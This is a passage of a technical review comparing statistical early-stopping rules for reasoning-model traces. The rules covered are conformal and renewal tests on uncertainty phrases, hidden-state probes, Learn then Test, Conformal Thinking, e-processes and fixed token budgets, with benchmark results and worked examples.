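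The conformal rule needs no Šidák correction, because each calibration score is the highest density over all the checks in a trace. The rule works however the phrases cluster and however long traces usually are, provided that new well-posed traces resemble the calibration traces in these respects. The limit also holds for small calibration sets, whereas the renewal theory is exact only as t grows without bound.

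Ties between scores don't invalidate the limit, but they can make the rule more cautious. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) uses the same rank argument and shows that the effect depends on how many scores share the threshold value. Phrase densities often tie because they are small whole numbers divided by multiples of 250. In the artificial example, about 10% of sound traces have a maximum of at least 0.008, but only about 1.6% exceed it. The false positive rate is therefore about 1.6%, and the test has less power than the 5% limit would allow.

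The same ranks also measure how unusual a trace is. Angelopoulos and colleagues define a p-value as the share of all n + 1 scores, including the new one, that are at least as high as the new score. The conformal rule stops a trace when its p-value is at most α. If a new trace's density exceeds all 200 calibration scores, its p-value is 1/201, or about 0.5%, so a practitioner could treat it differently from a trace that barely crosses the threshold.

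### What the limit does not cover

Exchangeability is hard to ensure because users' questions may differ from the calibration set in difficulty or subject. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that real use almost never strictly satisfies this assumption, and they deliberately tested their rules on different sets of questions from those used for calibration.

The choice of calibration questions can also break exchangeability. If a practitioner keeps only problems the model answers reliably, the calibration set will be easier than the questions users send. Hard questions probably produce more uncertain phrases, so the threshold would be too low for them.

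Even under exchangeability, the limit is an average over well-posed questions. The tutorial *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the example of a method that is always right about one group, which makes up 90% of the population, and always wrong about the other 10%. The method is still right 90% of the time overall. Likewise, a stopping rule could halt reasoning on every well-posed question of one kind and still meet a 5% limit, if that kind made up no more than 5% of well-posed questions. Problems whose solutions often contain phrases such as "answer cannot" would be at particular risk.

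The limit is also an average over possible calibration sets. Once a practitioner has collected one set and fixed the threshold, the actual false positive rate may be above or below α. The tutorial gives the distribution of the share of well-posed cases that the rule leaves alone:

Beta(n + 1 − l, l), where l = ⌊(n + 1)α⌋.

The brackets mean rounding down, and a Beta distribution describes a random proportion between 0 and 1. For n = 200 and α = 0.05, l = 10. If there are no ties, the actual false positive rate lies between about 2.7% and 7.7% for 90% of calibration sets, and exceeds 5% for about 45% of all sets. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) derives the same distribution and notes that it is wider for smaller sets. With 1,000 calibration traces, which the tutorial describes as sufficient for most purposes, the 90% range narrows to between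 about 3.9% and 6.2%.

The proof doesn't involve ill-posed questions, so it doesn't guarantee the test's power to detect them. It would hold for any number calculated from a trace in the same way, including the density of commas. A rule based on commas would meet the same limit on false positives but would probably catch few flawed questions.

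## How well does the uncertainty-word test work?

Xie and colleagues tested both rules on 12 open reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, from the DeepSeek, Qwen, Nemotron, MiMo and Skywork families. For each model, they set the thresholds on 200 sound GSM8K problems, aimed for a false positive rate of 5%, and kept those thresholds for every test. Four sets of mathematics problems supplied the test questions, each in a sound and a flawed version:

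- **GSM-MC** has 100 GSM8K problems with one key quantity removed.
- **UMWP** has 228 elementary word problems, which usually take fewer steps than those in GSM8K. Some lack information, while others have ambiguous information, unrealistic conditions, an unrelated object or no question.
- **MiP** has 52 of the competition problems from which Fan and colleagues had deleted a premise by hand.
- **MMLU** has 133 high-school and college mathematics questions. The flawed versions keep only the final question.

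Only GSM-MC resembles the calibration problems, so the other three sets show what happens when exchangeability fails. The table gives averages over the 12 models. Savings are the share of the trace cut on flawed questions.

| Test set | Renewal: false positives | Renewal: power | Renewal: tokens saved | Conformal: false positives | Conformal: power | Conformal: tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
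| GSM-MC | 3.75% | 69.75% | 60.69% | 5.42% | 70.92% | 63.30% |
| UMWP | 2.92% | 46.78% | 38.29% | 5.52% | 48.65% | 41.10% |
| MiP | 1.12% | 71.15% | 62.78% | 3.21% | 73.40% | 68.15% |
| MMLU | 0.75% | 66.42% | 58.80% | 2.63% | 75.31% | 69.83% |

When the rules stop a trace, they seem to stop it early. If the average counts unstopped traces as zero savings, the renewal test removed, on average, about 87% of each GSM-MC trace it stopped. This figure doesn't subtract the length of the reply the model then writes.

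The conformal rule's false positive rate slightly exceeded 5% on GSM-MC. This doesn't contradict the proof, because the 5% limit applies to the average over possible calibration sets, and all 12 models shared the same 200 calibration questions. Both rules had lower false positive rates on the harder sets, MiP and MMLU, than on GSM-MC, so these results don't support the worry that hard questions would trigger the rules.

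If 40 questions in 1,000 are ill-posed, as before, the renewal test would stop 28 of them and 36 sound questions at its GSM-MC rates. At its MMLU rates, it would stop about 27 ill-posed questions and only 7 sound ones.

Results varied widely between models. On GSM-MC, the renewal test's power ranged from 24% for Skywork-32B to 92% for Qwen3-8B. On UMWP, it caught 3% of flawed questions for the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. For MiMo-7B, the false positive rate on UMWP was 11% with the renewal test and 14% with the conformal rule, well above the target.

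### Prompts that invite abstention

The simplest alternative is to ask the model to abstain. Xie and colleagues tried one prompt that told models to answer only if confident, and a second, adapted from Ma and colleagues, that told them to read the problem critically and explain any flaw. Neither helped on GSM-MC, where models abstained on fewer than 6% of flawed questions, slightly less often than with no such prompt. On MMLU, abstention rose from 0.5% to 12% with the first prompt and 15% with the second, but the first also lowered accuracy on sound questions by about five points.

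Other prompts work much better. With Liu and colleagues' "I don't know" prompt, four of the models that Xie and colleagues also tested abstained on 48% to 82% of flawed UMWP questions and still answered at least 90% of the sound ones correctly. For each model, the abstention rate was higher than the share of flawed UMWP questions that either stopping rule caught.

The comparison is rough because Liu and colleagues used a different sample of UMWP, which included GSM8K problems, and because a prompt doesn't cut a trace short as a stopping rule does. But Xie and colleagues showed only that their rules beat two weak prompts, not that they beat prompting in general. They didn't test a strong prompt and a stopping rule together.

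### Length, confidence and entropy

The conformal method works with any signal, so Xie and colleagues also applied it to trace length and to two measures of uncertainty in a model's answer.

*Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models* (Yang, Si and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called DEER. Whenever the model writes "Wait", DEER makes it give a trial answer and measures its confidence from the probabilities of the tokens in that answer. If confidence is high, DEER ends the reasoning. Otherwise, it discards the trial answer and lets the model continue. Yang and colleagues designed DEER to shorten reasoning on well-posed questions. In the 2026 conference version of the paper, they report average reductions in length of 19.1% to 80.1%, with slightly higher accuracy.

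The second measure is entropy over possible answers. *Think or Not?* calculates it as

H = −Σ P(aₖ) log P(aₖ),

where P(aₖ) is the probability of the kth candidate answer after the reasoning so far. If a model considers $21.67, $26 and $39 equally likely prices for Kyle's book, H is 1.10 using natural logarithms. If it gives $26 a probability of 0.9 and each of the others 0.05, H falls to 0.39. The method in *Think or Not?* (2025) stops when entropy is low.

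Xie and colleagues reversed both signals, so that the rule stops when confidence is unusually low or entropy is unusually high. Trial answers are unreliable near the start of any trace, so they also delayed the first check. They chose the delay that caught the most flawed GSM8K questions. Each cell in the table below gives the false positive rate, then the power.

| Signal | GSM-MC | UMWP | MiP | MMLU |
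|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace length | 4.5% / 32.2% | 0.6% / 8.6% | 20.7% / 61.5% | 12.9% / 39.9% |
| DEER confidence | 5.1% / 37.3% | 2.1% / 18.9% | 16.7% / 62.3% | 20.2% / 52.6% |
| Answer entropy | 4.8% / 44.9% | 1.3% / 15.3% | 19.4% / 55.5% | 2.6% / 15.3% |
| Uncertain phrases | 5.4% / 70.9% | 5.5% / 48.7% | 3.2% / 73.4% | 2.6% / 75.3% |

On GSM-MC, all four signals have similar false positive rates, so comparing their power fairly measures how informative each one is. Uncertain phrases detected 71% of the flawed questions, compared with 45% for the next-best signal.

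The rival methods' thresholds no longer fit on the harder sets. A model solving a hard but sound problem may stay unsure of the answer for a long time, which looks abnormal by the standards of GSM8K. Phrases such as "missing information" are more specific to flawed questions, and dividing their count by the length of the text prevents a long trace from automatically getting a high score.

A test for low confidence can also miss flawed questions. Once a model has assumed a 25% discount on Kyle's book, it may be very confident in its answer of $26. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) finds that Qwen3 models tend to be overconfident in their trial answers even on ordinary mathematics problems. When Liu and colleagues ran DEER in its original direction on flawed problems, fewer traces reached the length limit, but more ended in invented answers.

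### The hidden-state probe

Xie and colleagues also trained Liu and colleagues' probe on GSM8K traces and set its threshold on the same calibration problems they used for their own rules. They tested it on four models. The table shows results for the two larger ones, again with the false positive rate before the power.

| Model | Method | GSM-MC | UMWP | MiP | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-14B | Probe | 3.0% / 64.0% | 4.4% / 56.1% | 30.8% / 88.5% | 30.8% / 97.7% |
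| DeepSeek-14B | Single direction | 5.0% / 68.0% | 6.1% / 51.8% | 7.7% / 84.6% | 2.3% / 87.2% |
| DeepSeek-14B | Conformal rule | 9.0% / 72.0% | 2.6% / 43.4% | 3.9% / 78.9% | 3.0% / 75.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | Probe | 6.0% / 88.0% | 2.6% / 68.0% | 40.4% / 94.2% | 40.6% / 95.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | Single direction | 11.0% / 99.0% | 13.6% / 89.9% | 19.2% / 98.1% | 12.8% / 95.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | Conformal rule | 4.0% / 88.0% | 6.6% / 68.9% | 5.8% / 82.7% | 6.0% / 86.5% |

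On the two easier sets, MiP and MMLU, the probe caught nearly all flawed questions but also stopped 31% to 41% of the sound ones. For the two smaller models, it stopped 35% to 44% of the sound questions.

Xie and colleagues suspect that hidden states mix many kinds of information, and that the probe relies partly on information that distinguishes flawed questions only in GSM8K. To test this, they restricted the probe to the single direction in the hidden states that varied most closely with whether a question was flawed. False positives on the harder sets fell sharply, which supports their explanation. They treat this version only as a diagnostic tool, but for DeepSeek-14B on MMLU it had fewer false positives and more power than the conformal rule.

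Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025) found a similar result in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, which tested whether a model can detect that a passage doesn't contain the answer to a question. On unfamiliar datasets, the share of unanswerable questions detected fell by an average of 30.2% for a trained classifier and 7.4% for a single direction. The best threshold still differed between datasets.

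Setting a threshold may be a bigger problem than finding a signal. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, trained probes that read a model's hidden states before it starts to respond. Probes trained on one set of mathematics problems and tested on another ranked a random flawed question above a random sound one 77% to 97% of the time. But for the two models they analysed in detail, thresholds set on other kinds of question flagged 94% to 99% of all mathematics questions. A one-line prompt inviting the model to abstain also outperformed the probe in all four models they compared.

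This suggests that resetting the probe's threshold on sound questions of the new type could remove many of its false positives. The keyword rules didn't need that step on MiP or MMLU. Resetting the threshold would not always be enough, because the probe's ranking can also get worse. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 probes to predict whether a model's answers were reliable, and most lost much of their accuracy when the test data differed substantially from the training data.

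The comparison may understate the probe's performance for two reasons. Xie and colleagues trained their probe on 100 pairs of GSM8K questions, while Liu and colleagues trained the original on 2,000 pairs of mostly harder problems, so the original might perform better on MiP. The rule also stops a trace if the probe's score exceeds the threshold at any check. Sound questions in MiP and MMLU produce much longer traces than those in GSM8K, so they get more checks and more chances to be stopped by mistake.

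### How much more could a text-based rule detect?

If a trace about a flawed question reads just like one about a sound question, no rule that uses only the text can tell them apart. To estimate how much power is possible, Xie and colleagues trained each random forest on half of the traces in a test set, with labels showing which questions were flawed, and used it to classify the other half. They recorded its power at a false positive rate of 5%, or at the stopping rule's own rate if that was higher.

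On average, the forests caught about 80% of flawed questions on GSM-MC, 63% to 65% on UMWP, 83% on MiP and 88% on MMLU. Across all models and datasets, the renewal test reached about 82% of the forests' power and the conformal rule about 85%, according to a line fitted through the results.

Xie and colleagues call the forest's detection rate a soft upper limit, because a better classifier could exceed it. Their own conformal rule exceeded it for DeepSeek-7B on GSM-MC, catching 50% of flawed questions where the forest caught 40%. On MiP, each forest was trained on only about 26 questions. The true limit is therefore probably higher than these percentages suggest, and the rules fall further short of it. But the comparison is unfair to the renewal test on MiP and MMLU, where the forest was allowed a 5% false-positive rate and the test's rate was about 1%.

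### Science questions

Xie and colleagues next applied the rules to 286 graduate-level science questions from GPQA and 152 non-mathematical questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields. They kept the same phrase list and GSM8K thresholds.

| Rule | GPQA: false positives | GPQA: power | Humanity's Last Exam: false positives | Humanity's Last Exam: power |
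|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace length | 42.4% | 32.1% | 23.7% | 10.9% |
| Renewal | 1.4% | 24.9% | 4.8% | 24.6% |
| Conformal | 2.6% | 32.4% | 6.0% | 31.3% |

The length limit stopped more sound questions than flawed ones. The keyword rules kept false positives near or below the target, but had less than half the power they had on GSM-MC. They also reached a smaller share of the soft upper limit, 47% for the renewal test and 59% for the conformal rule.

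Some of the "flawed" questions could still be answered. The researchers created the flawed questions by cutting each original down to its final question and answer options. One original describes a woman with a breast lump and asks which diagnostic test to do next. A model can choose the biopsy without most of the description, because no other option takes a tissue sample.

The researchers asked GPT-5.4 Pro to check 50 of the shortened GPQA questions, and it judged 43 to be unanswerable. On those 43, power rose from 23.7% to 27.5% for the renewal test and from 31.2% to 36.2% for the conformal rule. These percentages imply that neither rule stopped any of the 12 models on the seven questions judged still answerable. That is encouraging, but it also means faulty labels explain only a small part of the lost power.

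The phrase list accounts for some of the rest. A new list built from GPQA traces had 51 phrases, of which only 16 were on the original list. Using the new list raised the renewal test's power on Humanity's Last Exam from 24.6% to 34.1%, but it also raised the false positive rate from 4.8% to 7.8%.

### Check interval and phrase groups

Xie and colleagues also changed the rules' settings one at a time on the mathematics sets. Checking every 100 tokens instead of every 250 gave the conformal rule more power but noticeably more false positives. The change affected the renewal test less, increasing its power only on GSM-MC and UMWP. More frequent checks saved only slightly more tokens at the same false positive rate.

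Removing any of the three phrase groups generally made the rules worse. Removing the insufficiency group, which is the largest and includes "missing information", did the most harm. Adding phrases with "maybe" or "perhaps" brought no consistent improvement, and adding those with "wait" or "alternatively" often increased false positives on UMWP and MiP. These results support leaving general signs of hesitation off the main list.

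The renewal test's correction for repeated checks uses the median trace length, but the choice of percentile matters little in practice. With the 25th or 75th percentile instead, the average false positive rate stayed between 1.9% and 2.4%, and power stayed between 61.9% and 64.6%.

### Small test sets and artificial flaws

MiP has 52 questions, so each one counts for almost two percentage points. Even if the test gave no false positives in 52 for a single model, the true rate could still be as high as 5.6%, at 95% confidence. Averaging over 12 models helps less than it seems to, because all of them answered the same questions.

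The flaws are also artificial. The MMLU, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam questions had their context removed in the same way as the problems used to build the phrase list, which may have favoured the rules. The GSM-MC result is stronger evidence, because those problems lack only one quantity and the conformal rule still caught 71% of them. UMWP includes questions with ambiguous information and unrealistic conditions, but the researchers don't report results for each type. The experiments therefore provide little evidence of how well the rules detect ambiguity or contradiction, as opposed to missing facts.

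### Short, silent and hidden traces

Power is lower on UMWP partly because many traces are short. The rules first check a trace at 250 tokens, and many traces from the DeepSeek and Skywork models end before that. Failing to flag these traces wastes few tokens, but the user may still receive an invented answer.

The rules also miss any flaw that the model doesn't write about. In tests by Gu and colleagues, about half of the responses to incomplete questions never mentioned the missing information.

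Xie and colleagues tested only open models, whose traces are fully visible. When OpenAI released o1, it showed users a summary instead of the full trace. A summary may omit or reword the phrases on the list, and its length doesn't show how many tokens the model has used. A provider could still run the rules on the full trace, but a customer who sees only summaries would have to calibrate the rules on those.

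## What other statistical guarantees can a stopping rule have?

The conformal maximum-density rule limits how often it stops the model on well-posed questions, whether or not the model would have answered them correctly. A provider may care more about other errors, such as stopping at a wrong answer or losing a correct one that the model would have reached later. Several groups use labelled questions to limit these errors. Another method needs no calibration data and gathers its evidence during the trace. A much simpler alternative to all of these methods is to give every question the same number of tokens.

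### Certifying a threshold on labelled questions

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat the choice of a threshold as a series of hypothesis tests. A practitioner first decides what counts as an error. The next step is to set the highest acceptable error rate, α, and the acceptable chance, δ, that an unlucky calibration set leads to a threshold with a higher rate. If R(λ) is the true error rate with threshold λ, the null hypothesis is that the threshold is unsafe:

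H₀: R(λ) > α.

Rejecting H₀ certifies the threshold. If the rule makes k errors on n calibration questions, the practitioner can use the p-value

p = P(Bin(n, α) ≤ k),

which is the probability of k or fewer errors in n independent questions when each has a probability α of error. The threshold passes if p ≤ δ. With 200 questions and both limits at 5%, four errors give p = 2.6% and pass, while five give 6.2% and fail. The observed error rate therefore has to be 2% or lower to support a limit of 5%.

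Testing many thresholds makes it more likely that one passes by luck, just as repeated checks do within a trace. One remedy is fixed-sequence testing, in which the practitioner orders the thresholds from cautious to aggressive before seeing any calibration results, tests them in that order and stops at the first failure. Suppose five successive thresholds make 1, 3, 4, 6 and 4 errors on the 200 questions. The first three pass and the fourth fails, so the fifth is never tested, although it would have passed by itself. No further correction is needed, because the procedure can certify an unsafe threshold only if it certifies the first unsafe one in the list, and the chance of that is at most δ.

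Learn then Test's guarantee is stronger in one respect than that of the maximum-density rule, which limits the error rate only on average over possible calibration sets. With Learn then Test and δ = 5%, at most 5% of calibration sets lead to an error rate above the limit.

Conformal risk control, a related method, limits only the average error rate. When each question either produces an error or doesn't, it picks the loosest threshold at which the k errors in n calibration questions satisfy (k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α. This allows nine errors in 200 questions, compared with four under Learn then Test, so it usually permits earlier stopping. However, it requires that loosening the threshold never removes an error. Learn then Test doesn't require this, but it assumes that the questions are independent draws from one distribution, which is a stronger assumption than the exchangeability that conformal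 risk control needs.

### Predicting that the answer won't change

In *Thought calibration*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) apply this procedure to probes of a model's hidden states. They divide a trace into steps, average the last layer's hidden states over each step and train linear probes on these averages. One probe predicts whether an answer forced at that point would be correct. Another predicts whether it would match the answer after full reasoning, and a third predicts whether a step attempts an answer but adds nothing new. The rule averages a probe's output over ten steps and stops the reasoning when the average reaches the threshold.

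The second probe tracks whether the model's answer has converged while the model is still reasoning. It needs no answer key, because its training labels compare the model's answers only with each other. In one example, the model first reached the correct answer, 63, at step 38 of 48. The probe's output was 0.72 at that step, fell to 0.48 while the model rechecked its work, and rose to 0.99 when the model returned to 63 at step 41.

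The risk that Wu and colleagues limit is the probe's own average error, which is not quite the same as the share of answers that would have changed. The loss is 1 − f when the forced answer matches the final one and f when it doesn't, where f is the probe's output. If the rule always stopped at exactly f = 0.9, an average loss of 0.2 would mean that 12.5% of the answers would have changed. The paper also describes valid thresholds as those for which the test fails to reject H₀, which reverses the logic of Learn then Test, although the steps it lists apply the test in the correct direction.

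On held-out questions from the same collection of difficult mathematics and science problems, the probes cut reasoning tokens by up to 60% without lowering accuracy. With only 50 questions, each was worth two percentage points, so a small loss of accuracy could easily go unnoticed. On three other benchmarks the largest cut was 20%, and on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the method did no better than a fixed token limit. The correctness probe was overconfident, which Wu and colleagues attribute to questions that the model never solves. The consistency probe handled those questions better. On graduate-level science questions, it cut the most from long traces that would have ended in a wrong answer.

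### Separate thresholds for finishing and giving up

An answer can stop changing because it is right or because the model is stuck. *Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) uses two thresholds to tell these cases apart. The rule stops and answers when confidence reaches the upper threshold, and gives up when confidence falls to the lower one.

The lower threshold rises as the model uses up its budget, so confidence has to grow on schedule. If ω is the number of tokens so far and B the budget, a simple version is

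λ₋(ω) = u / (1 + e^(−c(ω − B/2))),

where u is the highest level the threshold can approach and c sets how sharply it rises. With B = 10,000, u = 0.9 and c = 0.001, the model needs a confidence above 0.04 after 2,000 tokens, 0.45 after 5,000 and 0.86 after 8,000.

For the upper threshold, the loss is 1 if the rule stops at a wrong answer, even if full reasoning would also have been wrong, and 0 otherwise. For the lower threshold, the loss is the share of the remaining steps, including the current one, at which a forced answer would have been right. If the rule gives up with ten steps left and a forced answer would have been right only at the last three, the loss is 0.3, even though full reasoning would have solved the problem. If every such mistake had this loss, a 5% limit on the average loss would let the rule abandon one question in six that the model could solve.

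The thresholds come from a validation set of questions with known answers:

1. Record forced answers and signals, such as confidence, throughout each trace.
2. For every signal and candidate threshold, calculate the average loss.
3. Add a correction of √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) for the size of the validation set.
4. Keep the candidates whose corrected loss is at most α.
5. Choose the one that wastes the least reasoning.

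Wang and colleagues set the upper threshold before the lower one. They repeated the test of Qwen3-8B on AIME problems with 40 random validation sets of 50 questions each. The error rate on new questions stayed below the target with the correction in step 3, but often exceeded it without the correction.

The correction comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any loss between 0 and 1 but is very conservative. For n = 50 and δ = 5%, the correction is 0.17, so no threshold can pass at a target below 17%, even if the rule makes no mistakes on the validation set. Meeting a 5% target would take 600 questions without a mistake, compared with 59 for the binomial test. The correction is also valid only for a candidate fixed in advance, whereas step 4 searches many. Wang and colleagues describe a stricter version that accounts for the search, but they used the simple one.

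Giving up can also raise the error rate among the questions the model does answer. Suppose 20 of 100 answers are wrong, and the lower threshold removes two of the wrong answers and 40 of the correct ones. Of the remaining 58 answers, 18 (31%) are wrong. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but expect it only if the lower threshold fails badly. Giving up can't increase wrong answers as a share of all questions.

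To measure the benefit of giving up, the researchers mixed questions that Qwen3-8B could solve with its full budget with questions it could not. When three quarters were solvable, the upper threshold produced most of the token savings. When half or fewer were solvable, many traces never reached high confidence and ran to the limit, so adding the lower threshold saved tokens at similar accuracy. But the lower threshold depends on the expected length of a trace, and it performed poorly when the validation traces were shorter than the test traces.

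A better signal makes such thresholds more useful. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) trains a model's confidence to match its accuracy, then sets two similar thresholds with Learn then Test. On problems from the American Mathematics Competitions, the model's accuracy was closer to the target than with two other training methods, and it used fewer tokens.

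### Limiting the wrong answers that users see

Chen and Li (2026), in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, apply conformal risk control to the final reply instead of the stopping point. They end the reasoning at a hard token limit, have the model write its answer, and then decide whether to submit it. Their signal is the average negative log probability of the least likely tenth of the tokens in the answer text. A cutoff on this signal limits the expected share of all questions that receive a wrong answer.

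With a limit of about 4,000 tokens and a target of 6.5%, the cutoff lowered wrong submissions from 30.3% to 5.8% on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems. The model was a version of Qwen3-8B that the researchers had trained to work within the limit. Correct submissions also fell, from about 29% to 17% of all problems. Of the methods here, this one has the guarantee closest to what a user would want, but it meets the target by withholding many answers. It also can't save reasoning tokens by itself, because the cutoff is applied only after the reasoning has ended.

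### Betting on the signal

Lee, Han and Kim (2026), in *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes*, avoid calibration data altogether. An e-process is a running total of evidence that a researcher can check at any time without raising the risk of a false alarm. The usual explanation involves a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1. Before each chunk of the trace, the gambler bets a fraction λ of this wealth that the next evidence, φ, will be positive. The evidence lies between −1 and 1, and after t chunks the wealth is

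E_t = (1 + λ₁φ₁)(1 + λ₂φ₂) … (1 + λ_tφ_t).

If the evidence has no upward tendency, meaning that its expected value given everything so far is never above zero, no betting strategy can make the wealth grow on average. Ville's inequality, which the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939, then gives

P(E_t ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

Suppose the gambler stops playing as soon as the wealth reaches 1/α. The average wealth is still at most 1, so the chance of reaching 1/α is at most α. If it were greater, those cases alone would bring the average above α × 1/α = 1.

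For a 5% level, the threshold is 1/0.05 = 20. If the evidence and the bet are both 0.5, each chunk multiplies the wealth by 1.25. The wealth reaches 18.2 after 13 chunks and 22.7 after 14, so the rule stops at chunk 14. If one of these chunks has evidence of −0.5 instead, it multiplies the wealth by 0.75 and delays the stop to chunk 16. Unlike the renewal test, this rule needs no correction for the number of checks, because the inequality holds over the whole trace.

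In practice, the size of the bet depends on past evidence. It is the sum of the earlier values of φ divided by (1 + the sum of their squares), limited to between 0 and 0.5. The first bet is therefore always 0, and in the example the rule would stop one chunk later, at chunk 15.

Lee and colleagues use answer stability as their main signal. After each paragraph of the trace, they force an answer and count how many times in a row it has been the same. They divide this count by 8, with a maximum of 1, and smooth the result. Two e-processes then use the smoothed signal:

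- The commit stream's evidence is the signal minus its own slow-moving average. If its wealth reaches the threshold first, the rule returns the current answer.
- The abstain stream's evidence is 1 when the signal falls, −1 when it rises and 0 when it stays the same. If its wealth reaches the threshold first, the rule gives up on the question.

A rise in stability therefore adds evidence for committing and removes evidence for abstaining.

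A stopping rule can also use answer stability without any such guarantee. In *ESTAR*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) give a classifier features such as how often the predicted answer has changed, and stop the reasoning when the classifier's score reaches 0.9. For Qwen3-8B, this shortened the average trace on medical exam questions from 2,412 tokens to 549, while accuracy fell from 77.5% to 76.8%. On AIME 2025, it halved the length, and accuracy fell from 70.0% to 66.7%. The 0.9 threshold isn't tied to an error rate, so a provider couldn't have used it to predict either loss of accuracy.

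### How the e-process compares with calibrated thresholds

Lee and colleagues compared their e-process rule with Conformal Thinking for three models on four sets of mathematics problems. The table gives average accuracy at several token limits, each a share of the full budget. For Conformal Thinking, it shows the best result from three signals at each limit. The e-process rule uses the stability signal throughout.

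| Tokens used | Calibrated, commit or give up | E-process, commit or give up | Calibrated, commit only | E-process, commit only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20% | 30.2% | 33.7% | 31.0% | 31.7% |
| Up to 40% | 39.8% | 51.7% | 48.5% | 49.1% |
| Up to 60% | 44.5% | 61.6% | 61.4% | 63.7% |
| Up to 80% | 56.2% | 67.7% | 68.3% | 69.0% |

The e-process leads the calibrated rule by up to 17 points when both can give up, but by at most 2.3 points when they can only commit. Much of its advantage therefore comes from the poor performance in this test of the calibrated lower threshold, which Lee and colleagues had set on only 50 questions. The result is still useful, because the e-process matches a calibrated rule without any calibration data.

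The method forces an answer after every paragraph, which adds 45% to 85% to the original trace's token count. The comparison includes these extra tokens. When the researchers counted computing operations instead of tokens, the e-process reached 56.6% accuracy at 70% of the full compute, compared with 54.8% for cutting off every trace at a fixed point.

### Why a 5% level doesn't mean 5% wrong answers

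Ville's inequality limits how often the wealth reaches the threshold when the signal has no upward drift but, as Lee and colleagues state, not how often the returned answer is wrong. An answer that becomes stable produces real upward drift in the signal whether it is right or wrong, so the inequality doesn't apply to that trace.

Committing early sometimes returned a wrong answer to a question that full reasoning would have answered correctly. This happened on 26% of all questions at the 10% level and 13% at the 1% level. Among only the questions that full reasoning got right, the rates were 36% and 19%.

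The paper's own figures also show that real traces are far from meeting the assumption of no drift. Under that assumption, the commit stream's average wealth at the end of a trace can't exceed 1, but it ranged from 158 to 1,118 across the 12 combinations of model and problem set. The paper also gives a weaker limit that allows for drift, equal to α multiplied by this average. At the 1% level, that limit is at least 158%, so it rules nothing out.

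Lee and colleagues also write that the same α transfers unchanged between models and datasets. The rule can be reused without recalibration, but its error rate varies. At the 10% level, the share of questions lost by committing early ranged from 16% to 41%. A lower α reliably makes the rule more cautious, but a provider who needs a specific error rate still has to measure it on labelled questions, and the researchers recommend adding a calibration step for such uses.

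### Is a fixed token budget good enough?

Developers usually report how many tokens a stopping rule saves compared with full reasoning. Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, argue that it is fairer to compare the rule with a fixed budget that meets the same limit on errors. Such a budget cuts off every trace after the same number of tokens and forces one answer.

They count a question as lost if full reasoning would have answered it correctly and the early answer is wrong. The limit applies to lost questions as a share of all questions, so it also limits the fall in accuracy. In one of their examples, the ages of Darrell and Allen are in the ratio 7:11 and add up to 162, and the task is to find Allen's age in ten years, which is 109. Qwen3-32B reasoned for 1,060 tokens, and these are its forced answers along the way:

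| Reasoning tokens | 0 | 128 | 256 | 384 | 512 | 768 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | 99 | 99 | 112 | 119 | 109 | 109 | 109 |

A budget of 512 tokens would return the right answer with half the tokens, but a budget of 256 would not. A rule that stopped at the first repeated answer would wrongly return 99, which is Allen's current age.

Dong and colleagues compared fixed budgets with a learned rule that forces an answer at up to 14 points in the reasoning. A small classifier predicts whether stopping would make the model get the question wrong, based on the token count, the confidence and stability of the answers, and the frequency of words such as "wait". The researchers certified both policies with the binomial test and fixed-sequence testing, starting with the longest budgets and the highest thresholds. The comparison covered 15 combinations of four open models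 and five benchmarks.

At a 5% limit, the fixed budget saved 20.5% of tokens on average and the learned rule 22.7%. The averages hide large differences:

- On GSM8K and MATH-500 with the two Qwen3 models, the learned rule saved 10.4 to 17.0 points more than the fixed budget.
- On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, the fixed budget saved 4.4 to 14.3 points more on average.

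Rules based on a single signal did worse. Even when the researchers could choose among four such signals, the rule saved less than the fixed budget in 13 of the 15 settings. A rule based on answer stability alone saved less in 14. Each signal sometimes favours stopping at a wrong answer that the model would later correct, and keeping such losses under 5% requires a threshold so strict that the rule rarely stops early.

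The fixed budget also benefits from the model's failures. Under this definition, stopping early can't count as a loss on a question that full reasoning answers wrongly. Such questions made up 18% to 41% of MMLU-Pro but only 3% to 8% of the mathematics sets with Qwen3. These failures don't fully explain the fixed budget's results, because the learned rule did better than the fixed budget on graduate-level science questions, where 37% to 38% were failures. Some correct answers to those questions appeared so late that any safe budget had to be long.

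In eight of the 15 settings, the better choice also changed as the limit on losses rose from 5% to 20%. It depends on price too, because if a provider charges for resending the trace whenever the rule forces an answer, frequent checks soon cost more than they save. In the mathematics settings where the learned rule did better, its advantage disappeared once a resent token cost 3% to 8% as much as a generated one.

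Dong and colleagues also tried a rule that uses hidden states, similar in concept to Wu and colleagues' rule. It saved 14.1% of tokens on MATH-500, about the same as the fixed budget, and 18.9% on MMLU-Pro, where the budget saved 31.1%. They used a simple classifier on one model, so a better classifier might save more.

When Dong and colleagues replaced the binomial test with Hoeffding's inequality, the learned rule's average saving fell from 22.7% to 0.9%. This suggests that the inequality may have contributed to the weaker calibrated results in the previous comparison, although Lee and colleagues didn't test this.

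### When the questions change

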